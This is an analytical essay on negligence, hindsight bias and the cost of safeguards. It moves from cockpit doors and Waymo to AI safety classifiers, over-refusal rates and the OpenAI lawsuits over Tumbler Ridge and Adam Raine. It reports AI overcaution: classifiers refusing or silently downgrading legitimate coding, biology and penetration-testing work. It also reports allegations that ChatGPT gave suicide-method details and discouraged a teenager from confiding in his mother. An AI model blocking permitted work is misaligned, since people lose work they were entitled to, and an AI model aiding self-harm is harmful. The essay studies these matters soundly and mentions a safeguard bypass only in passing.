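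That threat was foreseeable. The BEA lists several earlier crashes that a pilot caused, or may have caused, deliberately. When an EgyptAir co-pilot put a plane into a dive in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit but couldn't save the flight. In November 2013, a captain at Mozambique's national airline locked his co-pilot out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the ground, killing 33 people.

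It is less clear that regulators should have chosen a different door. The FAA's *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) rejected double doors for existing aircraft because they made it harder to escape and to deal with smoke or loss of pressure. The BEA still regarded hijacking as the greater threat, and wrote that "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who leaves, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the pilots' side, but recommended none of them because each would weaken security or add cost with little benefit to security.

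Airlines could also require a flight attendant to sit in the cockpit whenever a pilot left. Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two people there at all times. Airlines in many countries had already done this without reported problems, so critics can fairly ask why Germanwings had not. The extra person could have opened the door and might have made the co-pilot less likely to act. But in 1994 a Moroccan captain crashed his plane with a co-pilot beside him, and the rule also gives another person access to the controls. German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing the rule, and Lufthansa's airlines, including Germanwings, dropped it in 2017.

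The stronger doors reduced the risk from hijackers but increased the risk from pilots. That may still have been a good exchange, but nobody can tell from either disaster alone. Doors that passengers could force open looked like a careless design after the 2001 hijackings, and the stronger doors did too after a captain was locked out of the cockpit in 2015.

### Cars that stop or ask for help

A seemingly harmless safeguard in Waymo's driverless taxis added to traffic jams during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. If the software is unsure what to do, the car can stop or ask a human employee for advice. The power cut left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an employee to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the employees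 fell behind, and some cars sat in the road. Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The checks had caused little trouble when cars needed them one at a time, but in a power cut many cars needed them at once. Nobody could have predicted the date of the power cut, but Waymo knew how many cars and employees it had, and could have worked out beforehand what would happen if the lights failed across a large part of the city.

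An obvious lesson was that the cars should hesitate less. Eleven months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways from 11 November 2026 because they had hesitated too little. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another car that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

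Having the cars stop whenever the software's confidence was low would have been more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street, because a stationary car on a freeway can cause a serious crash. It also would not have helped if the software had misclassified the closure as an open road with high confidence. Preventing that error would take better recognition of construction zones, which is harder to provide than a rule about stopping.

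Waymo still has only a weak argument that hindsight bias affected the department's decision. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already paused freeway rides once that year over safety problems. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, so the severity of an accident can't have influenced the department.

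Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had stopped driving on freeways nationwide, which affected five of its service areas. The ban also burdens passengers, some of whom will take slower streets while others travel with human drivers. Whether this is safer depends on how Waymo's freeway record compares with those alternatives, including the risk to road workers.

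### Checklists that worked

Some simple precautions are as cheap as they look. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in Michigan to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Its checklist for doctors had five steps: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove tubes that the patient no longer needed. In 103 intensive care units, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months.

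The study had no control group, and other hospitals were improving at the same time. When England copied the programme, infections fell sharply, but no faster after hospitals received the training than before. Better evidence came from a randomised trial that Jill Marsteller and colleagues published in 2012. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter days in the units that began the programme first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those that had to wait. The first group started with a higher rate, which weakens the comparison, but the programme probably prevented many infections.

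To use the infection checklist, hospitals had to stock supplies, collect data, train staff and give nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. In a 2011 analysis of six Michigan hospitals, the estimated cost was about $3,375 for each infection prevented, compared with at least $12,000 to treat one. There was little risk of false alarms or new dangers, because washing hands and using clean drapes are harmless even when the patient would not have got an infection. The steps were already standard advice, and after 2006 a hospital with no system for following them could hardly dismiss criticism as hindsight.

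The case is weaker for the surgical safety checklist, which has staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and other basic points aloud. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then had almost all its hospitals use it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations there before the change with a similar number after it. They found that complications barely changed and that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance.

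Supporters of the checklist answered that many Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations, since the province gave hospitals little time or training. In a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, where departments adopted the checklist one at a time in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. If the supporters are right, the form is nearly free, but a hospital also has to pay for the training and supervision that make it work. A lawyer who blames a death on a missing checklist would therefore have to show what the checklist would have cost with training and supervision, and that the surgical team would have caught the error by using it.

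## What do safeguards on AI models cost in false positives and refusals?

A classifier, the AI counterpart of an emergency brake or a bedside alarm, is a program that screens what people ask a model and what the model answers. Many classifiers are language models trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier scores each message for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message, sends it to a different model or alerts a human reviewer. A classifier that screens answers can stop the model partway through writing one.

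The developer chooses the threshold, and every choice trades missed dangers against false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million harmless messages and 100 dangerous ones pass through a classifier that scores them from 0 to 1:

| Threshold | Dangerous messages caught | Dangerous messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
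| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 20,000 |

The developer sets the threshold at 0.5, and a message that scored 0.4 turns out to have come from someone who then hurt people. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught that message, but it would also have flagged 19,000 more harmless messages to catch eight additional dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the danger is and on what happens to people whose messages the system flags.

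Developers can balance blocking attacks against flagging harmless requests by first deciding how many false positives they will accept. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a pair of classifiers, one for questions and one for answers. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most attacks within set limits. Under one limit, the share of harmless multi-turn conversations the system flagged could be at most half a percentage point higher than the share the model refused without it.

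### Looking for 120 people among 1.2 billion

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false positives when the base rate, the share of examined cases that are dangerous, is low enough. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose that 120 of them, or one in ten million, are planning serious violence, and that a classifier detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

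It then flags 108 dangerous users and about 1.2 million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. If human reviewers then keep 80% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 dangerous users and 12,000 harmless ones remain, so more than 99% of the people still on the list are harmless.

Some of these assumptions matter much more than others:

| Assumption changed | Dangerous users left after review | Harmless users left after review | Share of the list that is dangerous |
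|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 12,000 | 0.7% |
| Classifier detects 99%, not 90% | 95 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01%, not 0.1% | 86 | 1,200 | 6.7% |
| 12,000 users are dangerous, not 120 | 8,640 | 12,000 | 42% |

The list depends heavily on the base rate and the false-positive rate, and better detection hardly changes it. Nobody knows the true base rate, which depends on what counts as dangerous. In the example, each person also has only one chance of being falsely flagged. If the 0.1% false-positive rate applied to each conversation, and everyone had ten a week, about 12 million harmless people would be flagged at least once.

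The estimate of the reviewers' accuracy may be optimistic too. The harmless conversations that reach them, such as dark jokes and drafts of crime novels, are the ones that most resemble dangerous ones. Reading 1.2 million flagged accounts at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 people. Tired reviewers who see one real threat in 11,000 cases could start to dismiss flags, as nurses can come to ignore alarms that are usually false.

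The safeguard can still be reasonable, because the burden also depends on how much harm each error does. If a false flag only gives someone a weaker model for one answer, the harm might be equivalent to losing $1, or $1.2 million in total. If the company reports all 12,000 harmless people left after review to the police, and each report does $1,000 of harm, the total is $12 million, even though there are a hundred times fewer errors. A company can therefore reasonably use a low threshold for switching models and a much higher one for calling the police. OpenAI had to consider calling the police about the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

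### What Anthropic's classifiers have cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one type of safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from examples that another model writes according to a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is forbidden.

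The first version that outsiders tested was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it almost useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first when they designed it and set its thresholds. They then wrote a much longer list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74%.

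A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts to get forbidden answers, compared with 14% without them. The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The increase was also more noticeable for questions about chemistry, which the average doesn't show.

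A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an older two-classifier system with three newer ones. They measured computing cost against the older classifiers and not against the model itself:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 19 |
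| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 150 | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 27.8 | 9 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5 |

Most of the reduction in compute comes from checking in two stages. The final system starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers the model already produces as it writes, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage therefore does little harm, because it leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

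If the older pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers did not use identical classifiers. Refusal rates are even harder to compare because the topics, thresholds and traffic all differed. The older type of system refused 0.38% in the first paper but only 0.073% in the second, so the new design can't account for most of the apparent fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals.

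The final system does not seem to protect less well than the older one. Testers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older system. One bypass is too few to estimate a precise rate, and Anthropic's own staff wrote both papers, but the change in the amount of computing needed is far too large for these doubts to overturn. The 0.1% false-positive rate in the example of the 120 dangerous users also looks realistic, since it is twice the final system's refusal rate, though Anthropic's figure is per query, not per person.

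### Why refusal rates disagree

A model over-refuses when it declines harmless requests that a safeguard mistakes for harmful ones. Researchers measure this by giving the model requests that sound sensitive but are fine to answer, and the results depend heavily on which requests they choose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, reports tests in seven languages across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the harmless requests when tested through the API without extra instructions, and 0.49% with the instructions that Claude.ai adds. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 0.40% and 0.91% under the same two conditions.

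Those rates would mislead a biologist. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models screen biological sequences, including toxins and harmless ones. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Haiku also refused none of the toxins, so it provided no protection.

The other two models show that a developer can improve the trade-off between missed dangers and false positives. Sonnet refused 82.8% of the toxins and Opus 76.4%, a difference small enough to be chance, but Sonnet refused almost six times as many harmless sequences. A better-designed safeguard can keep most of the protection with far fewer false positives, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If a plaintiff says that a safeguard like Opus's was available, a developer can't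 defend its absence by pointing to the false positives of a safeguard like Sonnet's.

OR-Bench, a widely used test of over-refusal, includes a difficult set of harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns that a result on this set is a worst case, not a rate to expect in deployment. A developer who cited such a result to tell a court that a filter refuses half of all harmless requests would overstate the filter's burden. A plaintiff who cited a refusal rate averaged over all of a chatbot's traffic could understate the burden on doctors, chemists or security engineers.

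The same paper reports a test on Google's Gemini in which a defence called SAGE cost less per query than another called ECSO, but refused 76% to 100% of harmless requests. Refusing almost everything takes very little computing, so a safeguard can be cheapest to run when users lose the most from it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a large number of false positives when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was much better at hacking and biology than the company's earlier public models. The model's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying its abilities, or building rival frontier models. In the chat app, a flagged request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Programs that used the API got a refusal unless their developers had arranged for another model to answer.

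At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the 0.01% and 0.49% in the system card, probably because an answer from the weaker model does not count as a refusal and the card's test covers other topics. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the safeguards also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, which refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

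Fable 5's false positives were mostly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to include a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one. According to a later Anthropic post, the company knowingly blocked a large share of low-risk work as part of this margin, such as looking for weaknesses that other tools can already find. It didn't intend to block debugging, log analysis or fixing known flaws, but expected to block some of this work by mistake.

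Anthropic also blocked penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its own systems, because the classifier can't distinguish authorized testers from attackers. Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as false positives, since the classifier worked as intended, so a developer's own false-positive rate can leave out much of a safeguard's burden on legitimate users. An honest tester's work posed no danger, and a court adding up the burden should count the loss of that work as well.

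Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which made the product somewhat worse for many people who had nothing to do with the original problem.

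Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says that an update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier over several weeks. Fable 5 now usually received questions about lab results or symptoms, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier "generally" triggers on dangerous requests, which leaves open whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

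The burden also affected Anthropic's business. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. By then, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

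One of the safeguards, a restriction on frontier AI development, had few false positives but still proved to be a mistake. Anthropic at first applied it without telling users. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. But people were getting worse help without knowing it, a problem that an over-refusal rate would not have measured. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

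### Age prediction and crisis routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses classifiers to look for people who need protection as well as people who may be dangerous. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18 and, if so, apply extra protections. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in September 2025 that users whose age was in doubt would get the teenage version. This low threshold for treating someone as a teenager protects more teenagers but misclassifies more adults.

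The age estimate can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may lose it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that these users get an email and can remove the restrictions by proving their age through a company called Persona. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults got stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI says that it never sees the identity document and that the data is deleted after the check. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling the ID check "a privacy compromise for adults" that it thought worthwhile.

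Complaints prove that errors happen but not how often. The base rate is at least much more favourable than in the search for violent users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of 1.2 billion users are under 18, and that the system finds 90% of them and misclassifies 2% of adults. It would correctly restrict 108 million minors and wrongly restrict 21.6 million adults, so five out of six restrictions would be right.

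OpenAI also announced in September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user seemed acutely distressed, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users complained that ChatGPT was switching them from GPT-4o, a model many of them were attached to, without telling them. Some said this had happened when they were discussing something emotional but were not in crisis. OpenAI replied that the switch applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model it was using if they asked.

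Distress is common enough for such a system to be right fairly often. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though it warned that such conversations are hard to measure. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. The classifier from the first example, with 90% detection and 0.1% false positives, would correctly flag 1.62 million of them and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other users. More than half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 11,000 when the task was to find 120 violent people.

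Mistakenly switching a user to another model also does fairly little harm, and a careful answer may help even someone who is not in crisis. False positives are therefore a much weaker reason for not routing distressed users to another model than for not reporting users to the police. A court should not let a developer use the figures for one safeguard to argue against the other.

### Judging an old decision by a new price

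Safeguards for AI models can become much cheaper within a year or two, while a lawsuit may take longer than that to reach a jury. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing, and a classifier would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. In early 2025, an overhead of 23.7% would have made the classifier cost $23.7 million a year, before counting any refusals. That is more than the harm it would prevent, so leaving it out would have been reasonable under the Hand formula. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest an overhead of less than 1% for 2026. The classifier would then cost under $1 million a year, and leaving it out would be careless.

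A jury that sees only how small a safeguard's burden later became will think the developer ignored an obvious and easy precaution. This error differs from hindsight bias about the accident because it concerns the burden, not the probability of harm, so jurors could make it even if they estimated the danger perfectly. Expert witnesses may make it too, since an engineer who uses cheap probes every day can easily forget how recently they became good enough.

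False positives do not fall steadily from one model to the next, however. Fable 5 needed a larger safety margin than earlier models because it could do more damage, so its users met more false positives even though classifiers had improved. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. It said the new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. A low false positive rate on last year's model is therefore only rough evidence of the rate to expect on this year's.

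Dates can also count against a developer. A developer that rejected a classifier in January 2025 because of its cost had a duty to keep reviewing that choice, and by early 2026 Anthropic had published a much cheaper design. If the harm happened in late 2026, the relevant cost is the one the developer could have found shortly before then. Its old estimate would be honest evidence about the original decision, but that decision would no longer matter.

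### Developers influence the price

Any defence that a safeguard would have caused too many false positives and refusals is open to a strong objection, because the developer decides how many people work on reducing them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The biology update took several weeks of work and removed most of the fallbacks. A critic can fairly ask why the company did not start that work earlier.

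Anthropic answers that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and that people with no interest in biology could use it in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of too many refusals, because Anthropic gave up some usefulness to keep the protection. A developer that released a model without the safeguard, and promised to add one once it had fewer drawbacks, would need a much better reason, because possible victims would bear the risk.

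The Hand formula can also apply to research on making a safeguard cheaper. Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 million over the year a model is in use and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the developer may leave it out. A $5 million research project has a 50% chance of cutting the safeguard's cost to $4 million. If it succeeds, the safeguard brings a net gain of $16 million, so the project is worth $8 million on average, which is more than it costs, and skipping it is careless. If the chance of success is only 10%, the project is worth $1.6 million and the developer may reasonably skip it.

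But hindsight bias can distort this judgment too, because once somebody has found a cheap method, the research looks more certain to succeed than it did at the start. The best evidence is what engineers wrote about its prospects at the time, and whether the company funded similarly uncertain research that was meant to improve the product rather than make it safer.

Smaller developers have less control over how often their safeguards refuse harmless requests. They may lack the staff, the computing power or the large volume of ordinary conversations that Anthropic used to measure refusals. They can copy published methods, which eases the problem Hemel described, that no single firm gains enough from investigating a precaution. But Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system's security, so a rival could not have installed the same safeguard as soon as their paper appeared.

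Commercial pressure also affects which errors developers work hardest to reduce. Customers notice false positives and can move to a competitor, as Perla's users were considering. The people hurt by a danger that a classifier misses are often not customers. A developer may therefore have good data on refusals but poor data on missed dangers, and a court that hears only the refusal data will get an incomplete account of the safeguard's value.

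## Were the precautions named in the ChatGPT lawsuits cheap and obvious beforehand?

The people suing OpenAI over deaths linked to ChatGPT name precautions that sound simple, such as calling the police, ending a conversation or checking a user's age. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI was careless to leave any of them out. So far there are only the plaintiffs' allegations, some admissions by OpenAI, and procedural rulings. Admissions are usually better evidence than allegations, but hindsight can affect them too, because OpenAI's staff know about the deaths.

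### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. She then shot six other people dead at the school and killed herself. The lawsuits that followed accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting her chats with ChatGPT to the police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

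OpenAI admitted much of the story in a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account, and staff considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a report. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but found this account only after her name became public.

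The families' lawyers say that OpenAI's safety team had identified the shooter, and staff allegedly recommended alerting the police. If they did, that is the most important fact in the case, because people who knew nothing of the shooting would have named the same precaution that the families name now.

Even without the recommendation, the evidence of foreseeability is better than in most cases where people suspect hindsight. OpenAI's system flagged the account eight months before the shooting, and reviewers considered telling the police, so the warning sign wasn't something people found only by searching old chats afterward. But the ban doesn't prove that the reviewers expected an attack, since banning an innocent user does far less harm than reporting one to the police.

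The reviewers may also have applied their rule correctly, since they were looking for imminent planning and the attack came eight months later. The rule deserves more criticism than the reviewers do, because someone months away from an attack may have no date or plan to reveal. A careful company could have noticed that weakness before any shooting by thinking about how attackers behave.

### What a report to the police would have cost

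O'Leary defended a high threshold by citing the privacy and security of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. A needless police visit can frighten a family, reveal private thoughts to parents or neighbours, and occasionally get someone hurt. People who expect ChatGPT to report them, including some it might have steered towards help, may also stop writing frankly about violent thoughts.

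OpenAI is also being sued over privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them by letting people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI might address that complaint by telling users plainly who reads their chats, so it doesn't have to choose between the two groups of plaintiffs. Still, human review burdens users' privacy even when it leads to no report.

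To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose an attack that kills eight people counts as an $80 million loss, and a report to the police would prevent one planned attack in four. Reporting a future attacker is then worth $20 million on average. If each needless report does $1,000 of harm, reporting is worthwhile as long as more than one in 20,000 of the people reported would go on to attack. If each does $10,000 of harm, because officers lose time or visits go badly, the threshold rises to one in 2,000.

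Both figures are far below the confidence that "credible and imminent" suggests. When the possible harm is this severe, a company can be careless in failing to report someone who will almost certainly never hurt anybody. That helps the families, but their argument would also commit OpenAI to reporting a great many harmless people. A court that accepts the argument should openly accept that consequence too, rather than consider only one user's case.

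OpenAI's records could replace most of these guesses. They should show how many accounts its reviewers considered in 2025 and how many they referred to police, who could say what came of the referrals. Reporting every account would have been a modest burden if the reviewers considered 500. If there were 500,000, the company would have needed a way to choose among them, and the court would have to ask whether Van Rootselaar's account would have ranked near the top.

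The families must also show that a report to the police in June would have made a difference in February. The police might have found no crime and closed the file, or they might have spoken to the family and checked for weapons. OpenAI argues that the trial should be held in British Columbia because the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those same institutions would also have determined whether a warning did any good.

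Once OpenAI knew the killer's name, it only had to look for one person's second account. Beforehand, it would have had to look for new accounts from everyone it had banned. If Van Rootselaar reused an email address or phone number, a simple match would have caught her with almost no effort. If she changed everything, OpenAI might have needed to identify all its users, which would be much more intrusive. OpenAI's quick discovery of the account in February is little evidence of which was true.

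### When OpenAI changed its threshold

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible because a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

The date of the change matters, and OpenAI probably made at least part of it before the shooting. Writing little more than two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago" to refine the criteria. She placed the changes to the referral protocol within the "past several months" but gave no exact date for the looser threshold. Dated drafts or instructions to reviewers would establish the date.

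If OpenAI did loosen the threshold before Tumbler Ridge, the change is good evidence for the families that the old threshold was too strict, because OpenAI could not have been reacting to the attack. It doesn't prove that the old threshold was careless in June 2025. OpenAI may have learned something between then and the change, and companies that improve their rules shouldn't have to concede that every earlier version was negligent. The families would need to argue that OpenAI could have asked the experts sooner. That argument has some force, since consulting a few specialists costs very little and better criteria would help with every potential attacker.

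OpenAI could also have rechecked recent bans when it loosened the threshold. O'Leary mentions no such check in the letter. Staff had already reviewed these accounts and kept the results, so rechecking them would have taken far less work than a new search of all users. The idea fits this case so closely that we should suspect hindsight, but a safety manager could have thought of it in the autumn of 2025, because anyone who loosens a threshold knows that the old one missed cases the new one would catch.

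OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who made that judgment knew what Van Rootselaar had done, and flexible criteria left plenty of room for that knowledge to influence them. OpenAI could test the claim by removing identifying details from her chats, mixing them with those of 200 other banned users, and asking reviewers who did not recognise the case which accounts they would report. The warning was clear if they picked her account and few others. If they also picked 150 others, the looser rule would have led OpenAI to report her only as part of a much larger programme of reporting.

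Sam Altman has apologised. Most people would expect a decent company to apologise after a massacre whether or not it had been careless, so the apology is weak evidence that the company was careless in June 2025.

The courts are not close to deciding these questions. In September 2026, 30 more plaintiffs sued, bringing the number of claims against OpenAI and Altman to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for leaving mediation, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province intended to join the litigation if it could do so without hindering the families. Later that month, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the American court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. The court appears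 not to have ruled on the motions by early December, and a ruling for OpenAI would decide only where the families can sue.

OpenAI has made a different argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It would be harder to claim ignorance over Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the chats. But knowing of disturbing conversations is different from knowing of a plan, and the experiment with therapists suggests that jurors who have just heard about eight deaths may find it hard to separate the two.

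### The messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, first for schoolwork and later to talk about his despair. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note.

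The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

If these figures are right, the warnings came before the death and were numerous enough to show a pattern without hindsight. But a court should find out when the scores were produced, because OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, and someone could have run the messages through it after Adam died. Scores produced when the messages were sent would show that OpenAI had the warning in its own systems, while later scores would show only that it owned a tool that could have given the warning. Later scores would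 still help the family, but OpenAI could more easily explain why it wasn't using the tool that way.

The last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, so a safeguard that judged each message separately would have missed the most urgent one. The safeguard would have had to act on the earlier messages or on the conversation as a whole, which the lawyers say OpenAI's technology could do. They also cite OpenAI's claim that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but that figure is little help in estimating false positives among hundreds of millions of users.

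OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says Adam told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he wrote that he had asked people in his life for help and been ignored, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

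The 100 referrals support OpenAI's case on causation, because they suggest that one safeguard was working and that he did not act on it. But they weaken its case on foreseeability, since OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have seen a danger its own system repeatedly detected. Both sides' accounts of the chats could be largely true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous help in between.

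### The safeguards the family names

The family wants mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Its lawyers also fault OpenAI for not refusing to answer and for not alerting his parents. These measures differ a good deal in their burden and in how clearly anyone could have seen the need for them:

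| Measure | Evidence from before the death | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to explain methods | OpenAI's own rules already forbade enabling self-harm | A user can claim to be writing fiction |
| End the conversation | Flags and repeated crisis referrals | It may abandon someone who is reaching out |
| Alert a parent | The memory feature allegedly held his age | False alarms, and homes where an alert could make things worse |
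| Verify every user's age | OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT | Adults lose privacy, and some teenagers get round the check |

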